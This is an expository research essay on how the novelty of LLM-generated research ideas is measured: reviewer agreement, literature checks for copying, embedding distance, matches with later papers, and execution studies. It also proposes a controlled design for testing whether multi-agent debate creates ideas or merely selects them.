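In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto had 49 researchers each write one idea for a study of language models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, wrote 4,000 short ideas per topic. Removing near-duplicates left only about 5% of them, and the model chose the best of those in a tournament. In 298 reviews, 79 researchers who didn't know the source of each idea gave the model's ideas an average of 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84.

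The reviewers often disagreed. *Navigating Ideation Space* (2026) examined their novelty scores for 98 ideas. Two reviewers of the same idea gave the same score 19.6% of the time and differed by 1.8 points on average, more than twice the gap between the model and the researchers. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement by chance, was 0.24. One expert's score is therefore a poor guide to the novelty of one idea, though an average over a hundred reviews can still be reliable.

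This disagreement also limits how well any judge can match the experts. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Ground, Iterate, Trace*, compared their model judges with the same experts and found correlations of 0.36 to 0.39. *Navigating Ideation Space* describes a similar figure as close to the practical upper limit, but a rough calculation puts the limit higher. If two experts' scores have correlation $r$, a judge that perfectly tracked the experts' shared view would correlate with the average of $k$ scores at

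$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}}$$

With $r = 0.24$ and two reviews per idea, this gives 0.62. Another expert would reach only about 0.30. The model judges therefore agree with the experts about as well as another expert would, and they could still improve a lot.

Experts may agree more when the question is narrower. In *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas* (2025), experts rated 51 ideas as novel, moderately novel or not novel, and their agreement was 0.64 on a similar scale. When they had only two categories and could consider only a supplied set of papers, agreement was 0.68.

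### Searching the literature

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, told 13 experts to assume that 50 model-written research documents had copied earlier work, and to look for the source. Of these, 36 were new proposals from a slightly reduced version of Si, Yang and Hashimoto's system, four were proposals that Si, Yang and Hashimoto had published as examples, and ten were papers from AI Scientist. For 12 documents (24%), the researchers who wrote the suspected sources confirmed serious overlap, meaning that the method matched earlier work step by step or that a significant part of it came from two or three papers. The figure was 36% when it included cases in which those researchers could not be reached.

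One of the four published examples proposed a way to estimate how certain a language model is of its answers. It matched a method published in 2023 part by part, but used the term "resonance graph" for what the earlier paper called a "weighted adjacency matrix". The system's own literature check and the expert reviewers in 2024 had both missed the match.

The 24% can't be compared with a human rate, because nobody searched for the sources of researchers' own proposals in the same way. Telling experts to expect copying may also lead them to see too much of it. In four cases, researchers who wrote the supposed source lowered the similarity score by at least two points on a five-point scale.

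To test automated checks, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o write disguised versions of 480 papers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o each recognised the copying about 89% of the time when given the source paper alongside the disguised version. When they had to find the source through Semantic Scholar, a database of papers, Claude succeeded in only 51% of cases and GPT-4o in 69%. Every item was a copy, so the test doesn't show how often the checks would wrongly reject an original idea.

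Web search is still not a simple remedy, even with newer models. When Sternlicht and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol unlimited web search, it scored 11 points lower than Claude Opus 4.6 did with five supplied abstracts, and it cost ten times as much. Related papers can also mislead a judge. One judge first agreed with reviewers that combining two concepts was novel, but dismissed the idea after reading papers that each covered one of the concepts.

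A debate that merges several agents' plans often produces an idea whose parts lie in different papers, and such ideas are hard for automated novelty checks to assess. Liu and Zhai planted the content of published papers in the set of earlier papers. AI Scientist's novelty check lowered its score 70% of the time when they planted a whole copy of a paper, but did no better than chance when they scattered the paper's claims across several earlier papers. OpenNovelty, which compares contributions one by one and cites its evidence, found every whole copy and 76% to 78% of the scattered claims. Even when a check finds all the parts, the idea may still be new, because combining known claims can itself be a contribution.

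A search that finds no earlier version of a hypothesis is weak evidence that the hypothesis is new, because an earlier paper may use other words. The instructions in *NoveltyScope* (2026), a system of agents that assesses papers, forbid treating a lack of counter-evidence as proof of novelty.

The way novelty is judged can reverse a ranking. Yu and colleagues had three model judges rate ideas from GPT-5.4, which was either prompted once or run inside AI Scientist. The judges first rated originality from memory, giving the single prompt 6.38 out of 10 and AI Scientist 4.69. They then scored how little of each proposed method had already appeared in retrieved papers on the same task, and AI Scientist came out slightly ahead, with 5.81 against 5.36.

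### Distance from earlier papers

A simpler automatic measure is the distance between an idea's embedding and that of the most similar earlier paper. For an idea $y$ and a set $X$ of earlier papers, with embeddings $E$,

$$N(y) = 1 - \max_{x \in X} \cos\big(E(y), E(x)\big)$$

The measure catches close copies well. Liu and Zhai found that it fell for 99% of papers when they added a paraphrase of each to the earlier literature. They then collected 197 cases in which a conference reviewer had disputed a paper's novelty by naming an earlier one. Adding the named paper lowered the measure in only 25% of these cases, because it depends only on the closest earlier paper and the named paper typically ranked eighth.

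A large distance from earlier papers doesn't prove that an idea is original either. Li, Tang and colleagues point out in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) that a vague idea can be far from every paper, while a useful extension can be close to one. VirSci, the simulated scientific community, averages the distance to the five nearest older abstracts. *Enabling AI Scientists to Recognize Innovation* (2025) objects that typical distances differ between fields, so the same distance can indicate more novelty in one field than in another.

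### Papers published later

A researcher can also give a system only the literature up to a certain date and check whether the system's ideas appear in later papers. A match suggests that the idea was new at the time and that someone found it worth pursuing.

In *HindSight*, Jiang (2026) had Llama 3.3 write 100 ideas with access to papers from before June 2023 and 100 without. In the first set, 81% of ideas resembled at least one paper from the following 30 months, compared with 42% in the second. A model judge rated the two sets equally good overall. Within the first set, ideas the judge rated as more novel tended to score lower for matching influential later work (correlation −0.29). Jiang concludes that model judges overvalue ideas that merely sound novel. But an idea scores well only if it resembles what the field did next, so an excellent but unusual idea would score badly.

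A more serious problem is that Llama's training data ran until December 2023, six months past the cut-off, so it may have included some of the papers the model was supposed to anticipate. A safety margin would require the training data to end before the cut-off, although Jiang uses the term for these six months. *IdeaScientist* (2026) screened for this problem by asking five models about ten later papers. None recognised any, but a model may be unable to describe a paper it learned from.

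Broad ideas also match later papers more easily. Li and colleagues had models forecast research in 52 areas of machine learning and rated a sample of the forecasts by how general they were. The most general forecasts matched a later paper 41% of the time, compared with 21% for the most specific. People can't easily judge whether an idea matches a paper. In an earlier exercise, agreement among eight annotators was only 0.135, where 0 is the level expected by chance.

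### Carrying the idea out

In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested ideas from the 2024 study by having people carry them out. They randomly assigned 43 ideas, 19 from researchers and 24 from the model, to 43 researchers, who each spent about 100 hours on the experiments and wrote a short paper. Another 58 experts reviewed the papers without knowing the source of the ideas. The table shows average scores out of 10 before and after the ideas were carried out.

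| Score | Researchers' ideas, before | Researchers' ideas, after | Model's ideas, before | Model's ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The scores of the model's ideas fell significantly more than those of the researchers' ideas on all four measures. The model's final scores were also lower, but with only 43 ideas these differences were not significant.

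The fall in novelty is odd, because running an experiment doesn't change what others have published. The later reviewers spent 52 minutes on each review, compared with 32 in 2024, and had a full paper to read, so they may have noticed overlaps that weren't apparent in the proposals. A proposal can evidently seem newer to its first readers than to later ones.

Execution is the only one of these methods that tests whether an idea works. It doesn't test whether the idea is new, since a method copied from a good paper should also work. It also takes a lot of work, about 4,400 hours for 43 ideas. Programs can now do some of this work in AI research, though a study of street trees, for example, would still take years. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a program that implements hundreds of ideas in parallel, and *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that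 more than 90% of two Claude models' ideas for training language models could be run this way.

### When debate selects an idea but appears to create it

Even a perfect test of whether the final hypothesis is new can't show that debate produced it. Suppose a model answers the street-tree prompt with a soil survey 90% of the time and with the street-works study 10% of the time. Experts who have searched the literature give the survey 5 out of 10 for novelty and the street-works study 8. A single answer therefore scores 5.3 on average.

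Now five agents debate, with two rounds of revision. We assume that they have no new ideas after the first round, but that if any agent has proposed the street-works study, they all recognise it as better and adopt it. At least one agent proposes it in $1 - 0.9^5 = 41\%$ of runs. The table compares this debate with having an equally discerning judge pick the best of a set of independent answers.

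| Procedure | Answers written | Runs ending with the street-works study | Average novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 1 | 10% | 5.3 |
| Debate | 15 | 41% | 6.2 |
| Independent answers, judge picks | 5 | 41% | 6.2 |
| Independent answers, judge picks | 15 | 79% | 7.4 |

The debate has only selected ideas from the first round, and the same number of independent answers would have been much more likely to include the unusual idea. Debate seems to make the model four times as likely to have that idea when it is compared with a single answer. Comparing the average score of the ideas before and after the debate wouldn't reveal the problem, because the average also rises, from 5.3 to 6.2, as the other agents copy the better idea.

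### A fair test of debate

A fair test needs at least three conditions. In the first, five agents with different perspectives each write an initial answer and then debate for two rounds, producing fifteen answers in total. In the second, agents with the same five perspectives write three answers each without seeing one another's work. In the third, a single model receives all five perspectives and writes fifteen ideas in one list, as in the matched comparison by Cui and colleagues. All three conditions use the same source material and the same request for unusual ideas, and all fifteen answers from each condition count as candidates, including the early ones from the debate.

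The token budget should also be equal. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) notes that each added agent gives the others more messages to process, and that reasoning budgets usually don't count these messages. The other conditions should be able to spend as many extra tokens on reasoning as the debate spends on reading. Such controls matter on tasks with right answers. *PACE* (2026) recounts that Ferreira and colleagues tested 23 models in 5,500 runs and found that debate often only tied with a majority vote, or did worse, when both could generate the same amount of text.

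Experts would score generation by rating a random sample of the fifteen ideas from each condition, rewritten in one format with no sign of their origin. They would search for earlier versions as thoroughly as Gupta and Pruthi's experts did, but with ideas from all conditions mixed together, so that any tendency to see copying affects every condition equally. To score selection, the same judge would choose one idea from each set of fifteen, and the experimenter would compare that idea with the set's average and with the best idea in the set. If the ideas can be carried out, one program should execute them all, as in the experiments by Yu and colleagues, so that differences in execution aren't mistaken for differences between ideas.

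The remaining step is to trace each final idea back to the first round. Let $f$ be the share of runs in which a first-round answer already contains a given idea. Let $s$ be the share of those runs that end with it, and $c$ the share of the other runs that end with it. Then

$$P(\text{final idea}) = f s + (1-f)\,c$$

Selection raises $s$ and creation raises $c$. In the example, $f = 0.41$, $s = 1$ and $c = 0$. If the debate also produced the street-works study in a fifth of the runs that started without it, the total would rise from 41% to 53%. Agents revising alone might also reach 53%, so debate's contribution is only the amount by which its $c$ exceeds theirs. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between 41% and 53% requires roughly 275 runs of each procedure.

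Some final ideas will combine parts of several first-round answers. In those cases, the experimenter could give the same answers to one model, ask it to combine them, and see whether it produces the same idea without discussion.

A transcript can show when an idea first appeared, but not what caused it. Yu and colleagues note that their own system records every step from the literature to the proposal but does not establish that the proposal depended on those steps. An experimenter can test this by rerunning the rest of the debate many times with and without the objection that seems to have prompted the idea. If the street-works study appears just as often without the objection, the objection did not produce it.
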